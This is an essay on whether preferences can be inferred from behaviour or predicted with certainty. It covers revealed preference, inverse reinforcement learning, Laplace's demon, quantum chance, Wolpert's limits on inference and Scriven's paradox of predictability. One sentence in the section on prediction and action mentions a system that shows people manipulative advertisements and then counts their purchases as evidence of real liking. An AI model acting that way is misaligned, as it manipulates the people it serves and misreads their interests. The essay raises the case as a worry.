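The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against economists who read preferences directly from choices. Choices also depend on beliefs, so any choice can fit any preference given the right beliefs. A man who drinks poison may want to die, or he may think it is lemonade. An investor who buys one stock over another probably wants a larger return and believes this stock will provide it. With the same preference and a different belief, she would have bought the other one.

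Some economists still avoid the problem by defining preference in terms of choice, as Samuelson proposed. Hausman's *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2012) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as writing that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. On that view, Omar has no preference behind his orders that an observer could get wrong. Hausman's earlier article *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) argues that economists should abandon the idea of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders turned a reasonable demand for testable theories into an unreasonable ban on unobservable mental states. Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2012) compares the rival view that preferences are real mental states to the view that electrons are real.

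Preferences are much harder to infer from behaviour when beliefs must be inferred too. Suppose a person faces ten situations with two options in each. Ten probabilities, one per situation, describe the behaviour completely. But if any situation can lead to any other, it takes more than 200 numbers to describe the person's preferences and their beliefs about what each option leads to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how researchers deal with this problem. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which leaves only preferences to infer.

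Researchers can also assume a preference and use behaviour to infer beliefs. A study of professional tennis players assumed that servers wanted to win the game, inferred their beliefs about where best to serve, and attributed their poorer choices to mistaken beliefs. This seems reasonable in tennis, where hardly anyone would dispute the goal, but few choices outside sport have such an obvious one.

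Bets alone may not separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, because money can be more useful to her in one outcome than in another. If a woman would rather win $10 if it rains than $10 if it stays dry, she may think rain more likely, or she may have more use for $10 on a wet day, when she will want a taxi. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* examines this problem, known as state-dependent utility, and concludes that a complete solution needs evidence of preferences beyond choices.

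People may also misperceive the results of their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example, retold here with restaurants. One diner lives in a city where two restaurants serve good meals 60% and 40% of the time, but he fails to notice half of the good ones. Another diner notices every good meal and lives in a city where the figures are 30% and 20%. If they start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their choices follow the same probabilities, so an observer who sees only where they eat can only guess which of them misses good meals.

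Biechy and colleagues prove that deliberate interference can expose some biases. If someone arranges a long run of bad meals at one restaurant, an unbiased diner stops going, while a diner with strong confirmation bias explains the meals away and keeps coming. The test would not expose a diner who overlooks good meals, since he sees bad meals as anyone else would, and using it on new customers would mean deliberately giving them bad meals.

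It is similarly hard to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that an observer can infer these preferences with guarantees in some settings, but that no guarantee is possible in others.

### What people already assume about one another

Still, Omar's friends would be fairly sure that he likes tart. People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include standards for what counts as a roughly rational choice. The assumption that people seldom do the opposite of what they want would rule out the reversed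 Omar.

This is probably the best reply to the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope to build on it. But agreement doesn't show that an assumption is true, since people who shared a false one would agree just as often. Successful forecasts give better support. Rawat and Rust describe a field experiment in which economists fitted a model to the control group, and the model then accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. Tests like this can refute assumptions that lead to wrong forecasts, but they can't distinguish between assumptions that lead to the same forecasts.

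Some behavioural economists try to recover true preferences by removing the effects of known errors from people's choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, an assumption it calls psychologically and philosophically problematic. Deciding which parts of a person's behaviour are errors already requires some view of what that person wants.

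### Asking Omar, or looking inside him

An observer could ask Omar what he prefers, but his answer is also behaviour, and his policy includes everything he would say. If he says he wishes he ordered the fruit salad more often, most people would take this as good evidence about his preference. But Erna, the dinner guest who left the last apple out of politeness, might also have said that she wasn't hungry. To take Omar at his word, the observer must assume that he knows what he wants and is willing to say so. That assumption is often true, and it rules out many hypotheses that his orders leave open.

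Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help distinguish preferences that lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice deciding whether to call or fold in a poker game against Bob. She might want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She calls, which is consistent with both motives. But suppose Alice runs on a program that anyone can read. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates her chance from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below 50%. Alice apparently wants money if she runs the first program and wants to flatter Bob if she runs the second, although both make her call.

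This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. The brain's signals have no names, though researchers have linked some of them to rewards. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, a Max Planck Institute project, uses activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain. This activity reflects the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected. A strong signal when Omar unexpectedly gets fruit salad might suggest that he values it more than his orders imply. That interpretation requires an assumption about how the signal relates to his ranking, since he could enjoy fruit salad more than he expected and still prefer tart.

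### Predicting the order without knowing the preference

A forecaster who only wants to know what Omar will order doesn't need to know which explanation of his behaviour is correct, because they all predict the tart. Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining hypotheses lead to the same result in the application at hand. Google, for instance, used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to model which routes travellers prefer. According to Rawat and Rust, this improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%, even though other rewards might have fit the data equally well.

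The ambiguity matters when the predictor has to act as well as forecast. If an assistant orders for Omar while he is in a meeting, it must decide whether to repeat his usual choice or get what he would rather have. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more worrying example, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

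The same problem arises for a new user when the predictor bases its prior on other users' behaviour. Suppose a café has records of 10,000 customers, 80% of whom ordered the tart. It can reasonably put the probability that a new customer will order tart at about 80%. If it assumes that people order what they prefer, it should also put the probability that the customer prefers tart at about 80%. But the records also fit the assumption that a quarter of those who ordered tart would rather have had fruit salad, while everyone who ordered fruit salad preferred it. Under that assumption, the probability that the customer prefers tart is only about 60%.

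Records of ten million customers would fit both explanations equally well. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out across a large group, but a mistake that most people share ends up in the prior as if it were a preference. The new customer's own orders may not correct this error either, if that customer shares the weakness for the smell of pastry.

Behaviour alone cannot justify certainty about what a new customer prefers, because the forecaster also needs an assumption about how people decide, and behaviour cannot confirm that assumption. A forecast of the customer's preference could still be correct, and a forecast of what the customer will do could still be perfect. The limit on certainty holds in principle for a predictor that has only records of behaviour, but it might be merely practical for one that could also observe how the customer's brain produced that behaviour.

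## Whether full knowledge of causes would settle a person's preferences

Suppose a predictor could examine every neuron in Omar's brain and knew everything that had ever happened to him. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now usually called Laplace's demon, that knew the position of everything in nature and the forces acting on it at one moment. If it could also analyse all this information, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

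Laplace had the whole universe in mind, but his reasoning also provides the best argument that someone could predict a person's preferences perfectly:

1. Facts about a person's body and history determine their preferences.
2. These facts act by laws that allow only one result.
3. A predictor could know the laws and all the relevant facts.
4. It could work out the result in time.
5. Therefore a predictor could forecast all of the person's preferences with certainty, even before any interaction with them.

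The argument doesn't depend on how good today's predictors are, so the poor results of digital twins don't count against it. The argument from induction would still rule out strict certainty about the laws themselves, as it does about everything else.

### Same causes, same preferences

The economist John Harsanyi relied on something close to the first two premises. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he looked for a way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and assumed that people who were alike in every causal variable would have the same preferences. A causal variable is anything that influences what a person wants, such as their biology or upbringing.

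The philosopher John Broome warns against reading too much into this. In an example from Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, a person's taste for comfort (*c*) and excitement (*e*) depends on their age (*t*):

$$U(c, e; t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

Suppose a formula correctly describes how a person's preferences depend on age. At 20, the person gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and excitement a weight of 0.8. At 70, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If one holiday offers 8 units of comfort and 2 of excitement, and another offers the reverse, the formula implies that the person prefers the exciting holiday at 20 and the comfortable one at 70. A predictor that knew the formula and the person's age would get both preferences right.

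Some economists had concluded that because the same causes shape everyone's preferences, everyone must have the same "extended" preferences, which rank both circumstances and the kinds of person one might be in them. Broome argues that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. If two people prefer different holidays because they differ in age, age causes their preferences but isn't one of the things they are choosing between. If everyone's preferences follow the same laws, they are predictable, but they can still differ.

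Identical twins can disagree about food, films and careers, even though they start life with almost the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. Genetically identical animals also differ in their behaviour, even when researchers raise them in conditions as similar as they can manage. These differences show that genes and a broadly similar upbringing are not enough to work out what someone wants. They don't refute Harsanyi's postulate, because twins who share genes and a home are not alike in every causal variable. One twin may have caught a fever that the other escaped, or had a teacher who loved opera.

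Some of the missing causes may be chance events in development, such as which of two neighbouring cells a growing nerve fibre reaches first. "Chance" here could mean that the event had a cause too small for anyone to have recorded, which would be compatible with deterministic laws, or that nothing determined the event.

Even in the second case, a predictor might not need to have foreseen the event. If something undetermined happened in Omar's brain when he was two and gave him a sweet tooth, a predictor can still find the result when he is forty. Past chance events are therefore more of a problem for predictors that reason forward from a person's genes and childhood than for those that can examine the adult.

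Harsanyi's postulate is more likely to be true, but less useful, if the causal variables include the present state of the brain. It then implies little more than that two people with identical brains would want the same things, and no new user will ever have a brain identical to that of someone the predictor already has data on.

### Quantum chance

Modern physics gives strong reasons to doubt that the laws of nature allow only one result. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) explains why with a game. Two players, Alice and Bob, can agree on a plan but then cannot communicate. A referee gives each player a random 0 or 1, and each replies with a 0 or 1. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case their replies must differ.

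With an ordinary plan, the players can win at most 75% of the time, which they can do by always replying 0. If they share a pair of entangled particles and base their replies on measuring them, they can win about 85% of the time. If each particle had carried a fixed answer to every possible measurement from the start, those answers would amount to a plan agreed in advance, and the players could not beat 75%. So unless the particles communicate faster than light, nothing settled the results beforehand. Experiments since the 1980s have supported the quantum predictions, and Aaronson considers physical indeterminism about as well established as evolution.

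Deterministic versions of quantum theory wouldn't help a predictor. Bohmian mechanics makes the same predictions as the standard version and in effect moves all the randomness back to the beginning of time. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has proposed that hidden links between particles and measuring devices produce the measurement results, an idea Aaronson compares to a cosmic conspiracy. Even if such links exist, nobody knows how to use them to forecast anything.

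It is less clear whether quantum chance affects what people choose. Whether a neuron fires depends on channels in its surface that let sodium in, and neuroscientists model the opening of these channels as random. A single particle of light could in principle nudge a few molecules near one channel. The channel might then open, making the neuron fire and eventually changing a decision. But the neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Aaronson quotes, says we don't know how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of warm molecules. We also don't know whether this chain of events would take seconds or days to affect behaviour.

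If quantum chance tips some decisions, it doesn't necessarily change any preferences. Suppose a random event in Omar's brain makes him point at the fruit salad when he wanted the tart. The predictor would get his choice wrong but may still have been right about his preference. Chance is a bigger problem for predicting preferences that people form on the spot. If Omar has no view about two unfamiliar cakes until the waiter asks, a random event could determine which one he comes to prefer, and nobody could have predicted that preference from earlier facts.

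This would make certainty impossible in principle in such cases, though it would still allow accurate probabilities. Physicists can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the odds very precisely, and a predictor might do the same for Omar's view of the cakes.

### Measuring a brain

Even laws that allow only one result don't make the result easy to foresee. The philosopher Patrick Suppes illustrates this with a simple rule, in Suppes (1993), *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*. Start with a number between 0 and 1, double it, and discard any whole part:

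$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n \bmod 1$$

Suppose the true starting number is 0.301 but someone measures it as 0.300. One doubling gives 0.602 and 0.600, so the forecast is still good. After eight doublings the true value is 0.056 and the forecast is 0.8. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely would keep the forecast accurate for only three or four more doublings. Mathematicians call systems with this sensitivity chaotic, and the weather is the best-known example.

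Sensitivity to initial conditions is by itself a practical limit on prediction, because a precise enough measurement of the starting point would still allow prediction over any fixed number of steps. The required precision soon becomes unrealistic, however. Sensitivity would be a limit in principle if physics also restricted how precisely anyone could measure the starting point.

Chaos can also leave probabilities almost unchanged. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that predicts a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly to the atmosphere could change whether the storm happens, but it would probably barely change the 23%, because the computer has already averaged over a vast number of possible histories. He thinks brains may be different, since a tiny disturbance can determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires, and one firing could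 lead to a decision that affects the rest of a person's life.

Many preferences don't seem so delicate. In the Twin-2K-500 data, most of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable from one session to the next, despite what had happened to them in between. A predictor would need much less precision to learn that Omar has always hated aniseed than to learn which of two unfamiliar cakes he will prefer.

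Aaronson himself suggests that quantum mechanics might prevent anyone from copying the state of a brain, based on the no-cloning theorem. A qubit, the smallest unit of quantum information, can be in a state *α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩, where the sizes of *α* and *β* determine the odds that a measurement gives 0 or 1. The measurement gives only one of these values and destroys the remaining information about *α* and *β*.

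Suppose a machine could copy a qubit onto a blank one without measuring it. It would turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what the machine does to a combination of states is the same combination of what it does to each. From the combined state, the machine would therefore produce

$$\alpha|0\rangle|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

Measuring both qubits in this state always gives matching results, either two 0s or two 1s. Two genuine copies would be independent, so one could give 0 while the other gave 1. The machine's output is a pair of genuine copies only if *α* or *β* is zero, so no machine can copy every state.

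If some of a person's decisions depend on quantum details of this kind, no scanner could record everything relevant without disturbing it. More speculatively, Aaronson suggests that some qubits, which he calls "freebits", might have reached us undisturbed from the early universe. In that case, nobody could work out even the odds of what they would do. If chaotic activity in the brain amplified them, a predictor could not give even accurate probabilities for some decisions. This would limit prediction much more than ordinary quantum chance would.

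Aaronson himself remains sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is consistent with known physics and testable. The main doubt is that the brain features that matter for thought may all be far larger than the ones that no one can copy. If what Omar wants depends on features such as the strengths of the connections between his neurons, a future scanner could perhaps record them without violating the no-cloning theorem. This seems plausible for lasting preferences, which survive sleep, illness and heavy drinking.

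Current brain scans reveal far too little about what people will do to settle the question. In a 2008 experiment that Aaronson discusses, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press at least four seconds later, and were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys a user would press next from their earlier presses, and it was regularly about 70% accurate. The comparison is rough, because Soon's team left long gaps between presses to prevent the patterns that such a program relies on.

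### Working out the result in time

A predictor with perfect measurements would still have to calculate the outcome. Suppes describes a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value using only its current value and those of its two neighbours, yet one such rule generates sequences that pass many tests for randomness. Stephen Wolfram, who studied these systems, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is essentially no quicker way to predict it than to run it or simulate it step by step.

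If Omar's brain is like this, the predictor cannot take a shortcut, but it can use a faster computer. Aaronson points out that predicting Bob takes only a little more computing power than Bob has. Suppes also mentions the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. That proof concerns what programs do over unlimited time, while a forecast of what Omar will want at six o'clock covers a limited number of steps.

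The finished calculation would describe neurons firing, and perhaps Omar's mouth saying "tart". To forecast his preference from this, the predictor would still need to know which brain states amount to preferring one thing to another. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle this, and how far details of the brain would help is an open question. The argument from causes therefore needs the extra premise that someone who knew all the physical facts could infer a person's preferences from them.

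A more general objection comes from David Wolpert. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he proves that no device can correctly answer every question about the universe that contains it. He defines a device broadly, as anything that can be set up in some way, with any data and programs, and then gives a yes or no answer. A device can infer a feature of the universe if, for each possible value of that feature, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?"

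The proof uses a question about the device's own answer, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. Wolpert extends this to predictions about the outside world. In a deterministic universe, a yes from the device at noon leads to one set of possible states at one o'clock, and a no leads to others. The device therefore can't reliably answer at noon whether the one o'clock state will be among those that follow from a no.

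The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of computers. It holds even if someone gives the device the right answer in advance, because the device would still have to give a wrong one. Laplace couldn't avoid the result by building a second demon for the question that defeats the first, and an overseer to decide which of them to consult. Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), treats Laplace and all his demons as one larger device, to which the same theorem applies.

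However, the theorem shows only that every device fails at something, not that every device fails at forecasting preferences. Wolpert also proves that for any particular thing someone might want to know about the universe, there is a possible device that infers it, though this mathematical result doesn't show that anyone could build the device. The theorem therefore rules out an infallible predictor of everything but leaves open whether something could infallibly predict all of Omar's preferences. Predicting his preferences would raise the same difficulty only if they depended in certain ways on the predictor's answer.

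### Predictors inside and outside the world

Whether a forecast can affect the person depends on whether the predictor is inside the universe it predicts. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes external predictors from embedded ones. An external predictor is outside the universe it predicts, so its forecasts are not events in that universe and can't change anything there. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its forecasts are physical events, such as ink on paper or currents in a computer, and can have effects.

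According to Rummens and Cuypers, if determinism is true, an external predictor with perfect knowledge could foresee everything, but a predictor embedded in the universe it predicts might not be able to. Their main argument involves a person who learns of a forecast and defies it. Laplace's demon makes most sense as an external predictor. Every actual predictor is embedded, including Omar's sister, a recommender system and any computer anyone will ever build.

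The argument from causes is therefore much more persuasive for an external predictor. If the universe is deterministic, we can stipulate that this predictor knows all the facts and calculates instantly. But nobody could consult it, because if it told a café what Omar would want, its forecast would become an event in the world and the predictor would no longer be external.

An embedded predictor has to collect facts by physical means, which disturb what it is measuring. Karl Popper wrote that avoiding this would take a "one-way membrane" that lets information out of a system but no influence in. Rummens and Cuypers argue that no such membrane can exist, since gravity and electromagnetism act at any distance.

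Often the disturbance is too small to matter. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but the astronomer can ignore it when calculating the planet's orbit. A forecast of Omar's preferences that stays in a locked drawer may have almost as little effect on him. An embedded predictor might therefore make a perfect forecast in some cases, but determinism alone can't establish that this is possible. We also have to ask what the predictor did to get its information.

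### Whether measurement is already interaction

This makes it unclear whether such a predictor could know enough about Omar "before any interaction". Aaronson observes that putting someone in a brain scanner changes their state, and so does interviewing them or even walking past them. If a predictor may not change the person at all, accurate prediction seems hopeless, though for a reason he finds uninteresting. If it may do anything, it could shoot the person and correctly predict that they will lie still. He concludes that we have to decide which interventions to allow.

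Aaronson's formal definition of predictability allows a good deal of interaction. The predictor starts with only the information that the person belongs to some class, such as human beings. It then watches the person and can ask questions for as long as it needs before making its forecasts. Aaronson doesn't let it start with a perfect copy of the person, because that would make the task trivial.

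There is a good case that a complete scan would end the cold start, because Omar's memories of hundreds of tarts would give the predictor a record of his choices. Laplace's demon would likewise know every order he had ever placed. Leaving out his past choices wouldn't restore the cold start, since they helped form the habits that the predictor forecasts.

An exact simulation looks even more like interaction. Aaronson argues that a person could base a decision on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters, so a reliable predictor of such decisions would need a simulation detailed enough to amount to another copy of the person. Asking the simulated Omar which cake he prefers would then be much like asking Omar, and the predictor would be reporting the answer the copy had already given.

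On the other side, nothing has happened to the Omar who is about to walk into the café, and he remembers no interview. Simulating Jupiter does not involve interacting with the planet, and it isn't obvious why simulating a person should be different. Aaronson's argument also applies only to a predictor that must be right about even the strangest decisions. Omar's friends don't need to build a copy of him to predict that he will order the tart.

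The case against seems right about the simulation itself, if interaction means affecting the person. But an embedded predictor would need very detailed measurements to build an exact simulation, and someone would have to make them. If a hospital had scanned Omar years earlier, the predictor could use the scan without contacting him, much as the researchers used survey files to predict Charles's grades. The hospital would still have interacted with Omar, though, and his brain would have changed since the scan.

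## What happens when the person learns of the prediction

Suppose a predictor forecasts that Omar will order the apple tart, and the waiter tells him so before he orders. Omar might still order the tart. He might also order the fruit salad just to prove the forecast wrong, and if he always reacts this way, any forecast the waiter tells him will be wrong.

Philosophers call an agent contrapredictive if it does something else whenever it learns what someone has predicted it will do. The waiter can try to avoid this problem by not telling Omar the prediction, but the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this is not always enough, because Omar may be able to work it out for himself.

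### Scriven's proof

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a predictor trying to infer a person's choice from a body of information. His proof has three conditions:

1. The person chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. The person wants to falsify the prediction more than they want any particular option.
3. The person knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies before the time comes to choose.

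The second condition has an exact form. Write *v*<sub>i</sub> for the value of option *i* to the person if the predictor expected them to take it, and *u* for the extra value of taking an option that the predictor did not expect. The person is contrapredictive if

$$u > \max_i v_i - \min_i v_i.$$

Suppose Omar values a predicted tart at 10 and a predicted fruit salad at 6, and surprising the café is worth another 5 to him. Since 5 is more than the difference of 4, he does best by defying the forecast, whichever it is:

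| | Café expects tart | Café expects fruit salad |
|---|---|---|
| Omar orders tart | 10 | 15 |
| Omar orders fruit salad | 11 | 6 |

If a surprise were worth only 3 to him, he would order the tart whatever the café expected, so a forecast of "tart" would be correct even if he learned of it.

With the conditions in place, the proof is short:

1. Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that Omar will order the tart.
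2. The predictor is rational and accepts the information, so it predicts the tart.
3. Omar knows the information and can calculate what it implies, so he discovers this prediction before he orders.
4. He would rather surprise the predictor than have the tart, so he orders the fruit salad.
5. The information therefore did not correctly imply that he would order the tart, which contradicts step 1.

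The same reasoning applies to the fruit salad. The information must imply either a false forecast or no forecast at all. If every item in it is true, it can't imply a false forecast, so it implies none. Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," and in this case the predictor has no forecast to keep secret.

The predictor can't solve this problem by expecting defiance and reversing its forecast. Lewis and Richardson (1966) explain why in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, although they reject the proof for a different reason. The predictor can reverse its forecast as often as it likes, but if it ever settles on a final one, Omar will duplicate that forecast and defy it. A second predictor could watch the first and correctly forecast Omar's defiance, but only if he isn't also trying to defy the second. According to Scriven, a person with n options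 can defy at most n − 1 predictors. Defiance is also less informative when there are many options. If there are twenty cakes and Omar is sure to defy a forecast of "tart", an observer still doesn't know which of the other nineteen he will order.

Scriven uses an experiment to answer another possible objection, that Omar would have to do what a predictor predicted if it knew everything about him. Someone guesses whether Omar will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to answer "left" or "right", so each guess has an even chance of matching its answer. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Omar has almost certainly defied the predictor's answer at least once. The argument is less conclusive than it looks, because an all-knowing predictor that had to announce its answer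 would have no right answer to give. But it is hard to deny that a person can learn to turn left on hearing "right".

Scriven concludes that causes can explain a contrary choice without making it predictable. Something may well cause Omar to order the fruit salad, and a psychologist could identify the cause afterwards. He infers that psychologists will never be able to predict everything that other psychologists do.

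The proof fails if Omar is wrong about what information the predictor has. Suppose he thinks the café has seen only his phone orders, which were all for fruit salad. He expects it to predict fruit salad, so he orders the tart. If the café knew about his mistake, it could correctly predict the tart.

New customers will usually know little about what information the predictor has, but one who wants to prove it wrong may not need to know much. A café that knows nothing about its visitors will presumably predict that each will order its bestseller, which may be named on a sign by the door. A customer could then defy the prediction by ordering something else.

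### Whether both can finish the calculation

To defy a secret prediction, Omar has to duplicate the predictor's calculation before he orders. But the predictor must also have enough computing power to finish its calculation, or its failure would show only that it was too slow. Lewis and Richardson point out that Scriven assumes both can finish. They call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

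The predictor and Omar must each take account of the other's calculation. Suppose, to simplify, that each has to simulate the other and so needs at least one more step than the other has. They can't both have more steps, so they can't both finish. If the predictor has more, it completes a correct forecast that Omar has no time to discover. If Omar has more, the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess.

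Lewis and Richardson agree that for any predictor there could be an avoider whom it can't predict. Scriven needs the stronger claim that some avoider could defeat every predictor, which does not follow:

$$\forall P\,\exists A\,(A \text{ defeats } P) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \exists A\,\forall P\,(A \text{ defeats } P)$$

For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to succeed, but no single predictor can predict every possible avoider. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, so there is no largest whole number.

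Scriven could instead suppose that Omar can calculate for as long as he needs, and so outlast any limited predictor. But the predictor could be unlimited too. Then either both eventually finish, which restates the Compatibility Premise, or both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle, and if Omar did calculate forever, he would never order.

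If they are right, the limit on secretly predicting any particular avoider is practical, because more computation would remove it. The limit would hold in principle only if the Compatibility Premise were true, and Scriven gives no argument for that premise.

### When the person sees the forecast

The race to finish disappears if somebody shows Omar the forecast, because he then has nothing to calculate. In the version of the problem given by Rummens and Cuypers, a predictor must print a 0 or a 1 at a fixed time before the person chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose that 0 means fruit salad and 1 means tart, that the predictor prints its slip at 5:55, and that Omar reads it and orders at six. Write *P* for the number on the slip and *A* for Omar's order. The prediction is correct if *P* = *A*, but Omar always makes *A* the opposite of *P*. For the prediction to be correct, the predictor would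 need a number for which

$$P = \text{not-}P,$$

and neither 0 nor 1 will do.

More knowledge about Omar doesn't help. Suppose the engineers program the predictor to print 0 whenever it is stuck. Anyone who understands the arrangement can then work out that Omar will order the tart, and so can the predictor. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that the predictor could even store this correct forecast in its memory, but it can't show Omar the forecast without making it false.

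Rummens and Cuypers think that this also answers Lewis and Richardson, whose objection depends on how fast each side can calculate. They consider three kinds of race:

- If both sides have finite speed, the faster one wins, but for any predictor we can imagine a faster avoider.
- If both are infinitely fast, the forecast flips between 0 and 1 and never settles.
- If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can win by waiting until the avoider has no time left to react, which is hardly a prediction.

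Fixing the time at 5:55 removes the race, since Omar needs only a moment to read the slip. This is a good answer for predictions that the person sees, where no amount of computing power would help the predictor. It doesn't defend Scriven's claim about secret predictions, because the avoider still has to finish a calculation in that case.

Even a machine with no free will or mind can defy a prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other. A beginner could program one. This seems puzzling because, if the laws of nature allow only one result, a predictor that knew all the facts should be able to say which light the box will flash, yet the box will falsify any prediction it receives.

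Ismael's solution has two parts. First, determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe could know enough to predict everything. No signal travels faster than light, so a predictor working five minutes ahead can't yet know about events happening up to five light-minutes away, although their effects could arrive in time to matter. Second, the forecast is one of the causes of what the box does. To predict the light, the predictor would first have to predict its own forecast, and doing so would give it a reason to change that forecast.

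The second part seems to explain most of the failure. Events halfway to the sun rarely influence a box on a table, and a predictor could know everything relevant about the box's wiring and still fail. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst makes a similar point about measurement errors. An engineer could build the device so sturdily that small errors made no difference to its output, so these errors don't explain why the forecast must fail.

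Some critics think there is nothing to explain. In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) compare the puzzle to someone who claims to have correctly predicted that you will eat eggs tomorrow, and adds that hearing this will make you choose not to. The claim contradicts itself, but that doesn't show that breakfasts are unpredictable. In their view, we can likewise accept that a perfect predictor is possible and deny that it could ever give a working box a correct forecast. Dorst agrees that giving the box a correct forecast is logically impossible but would still like to know why, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains a theorem to one that only establishes it.

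Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, imagines a predictor that must announce which of two bulbs will light by pressing the button of the same colour. The green button lights the red bulb and the red button lights the green one, so the announcement is always wrong, even if the predictor fully understands the wiring. Syrakos concludes that the puzzle shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it.

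These critics seem right that the case poses no threat to determinism. It does limit, in principle, what a predictor can correctly tell someone who will act against any prediction they hear, though it doesn't limit what the predictor can know.

### Sealed predictions

If the prediction stays in a sealed envelope until Omar has ordered, he can't deliberately defy it unless he can duplicate the calculation. But for most purposes, a prediction is useful only if someone acts on it before the choice, and acting on it can reveal it to the person choosing.

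Scriven gives the example of an insurer that turns down a driver with a terrible record. Even without an announced forecast, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. A recommender system also reveals something about its forecast whenever it puts a film at the top of the screen. If a café starts warming a tart when Omar walks in, he can tell from the smell that the café expects him to order one. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret information about an opponent to save it until there is a lot to gain, since using it once may reveal it.

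In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that this kind of feedback can prevent rational players from learning to predict one another. Suppose two players repeatedly show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and each knows their own exact payoffs but not the other's. If both learned to forecast well, each would know roughly how likely the other was to show heads. Unless those odds exactly balanced a player's payoffs, that player would have a definite best move, which the opponent could predict and exploit. One of the two would always have a reason to switch, and the old forecasts would fail.

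Foster and Young showed that in some games of this kind, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other's behaviour, even approximately, under any learning rule. Their theorem covers players who learn only from each other's actions, so it doesn't cover what someone could learn from a brain scan. It also concerns opponents, whereas a person choosing a film usually gains when the system guesses their taste correctly. A customer haggling over a carpet is more like an opponent, because they don't want the seller to predict the highest price they would pay.

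### Predicting the wish to be unpredictable

All these results concern choices rather than the preferences that a perfect predictor would have to get right. Omar's contrary behaviour comes from a stable ranking. In the earlier table, he most prefers a tart that the café didn't predict, then a fruit salad it didn't predict, then a predicted tart and lastly a predicted fruit salad. A predictor could show Omar this ranking and still be right about all of it.

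A forecast of Omar's preference can stay correct after he sees it, because he could only make it wrong by changing the preference, and people usually can't do that at will. If the waiter tells him that he likes tart better than fruit salad, he can order the fruit salad and insist that he always preferred it. That would falsify a forecast of his order or his words, but he would still like tart better.

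This reply works only if we include the forecast in the description of the options. Whether Omar prefers the tart to the fruit salad, all things considered, depends on what the café expects. When it expects him to choose the tart, he would rather have the fruit salad. Erna's case is similar, since she wanted an apple but not the last apple. A predictor that describes Omar's options too crudely will mistake changes in circumstances for reversals in his preferences.

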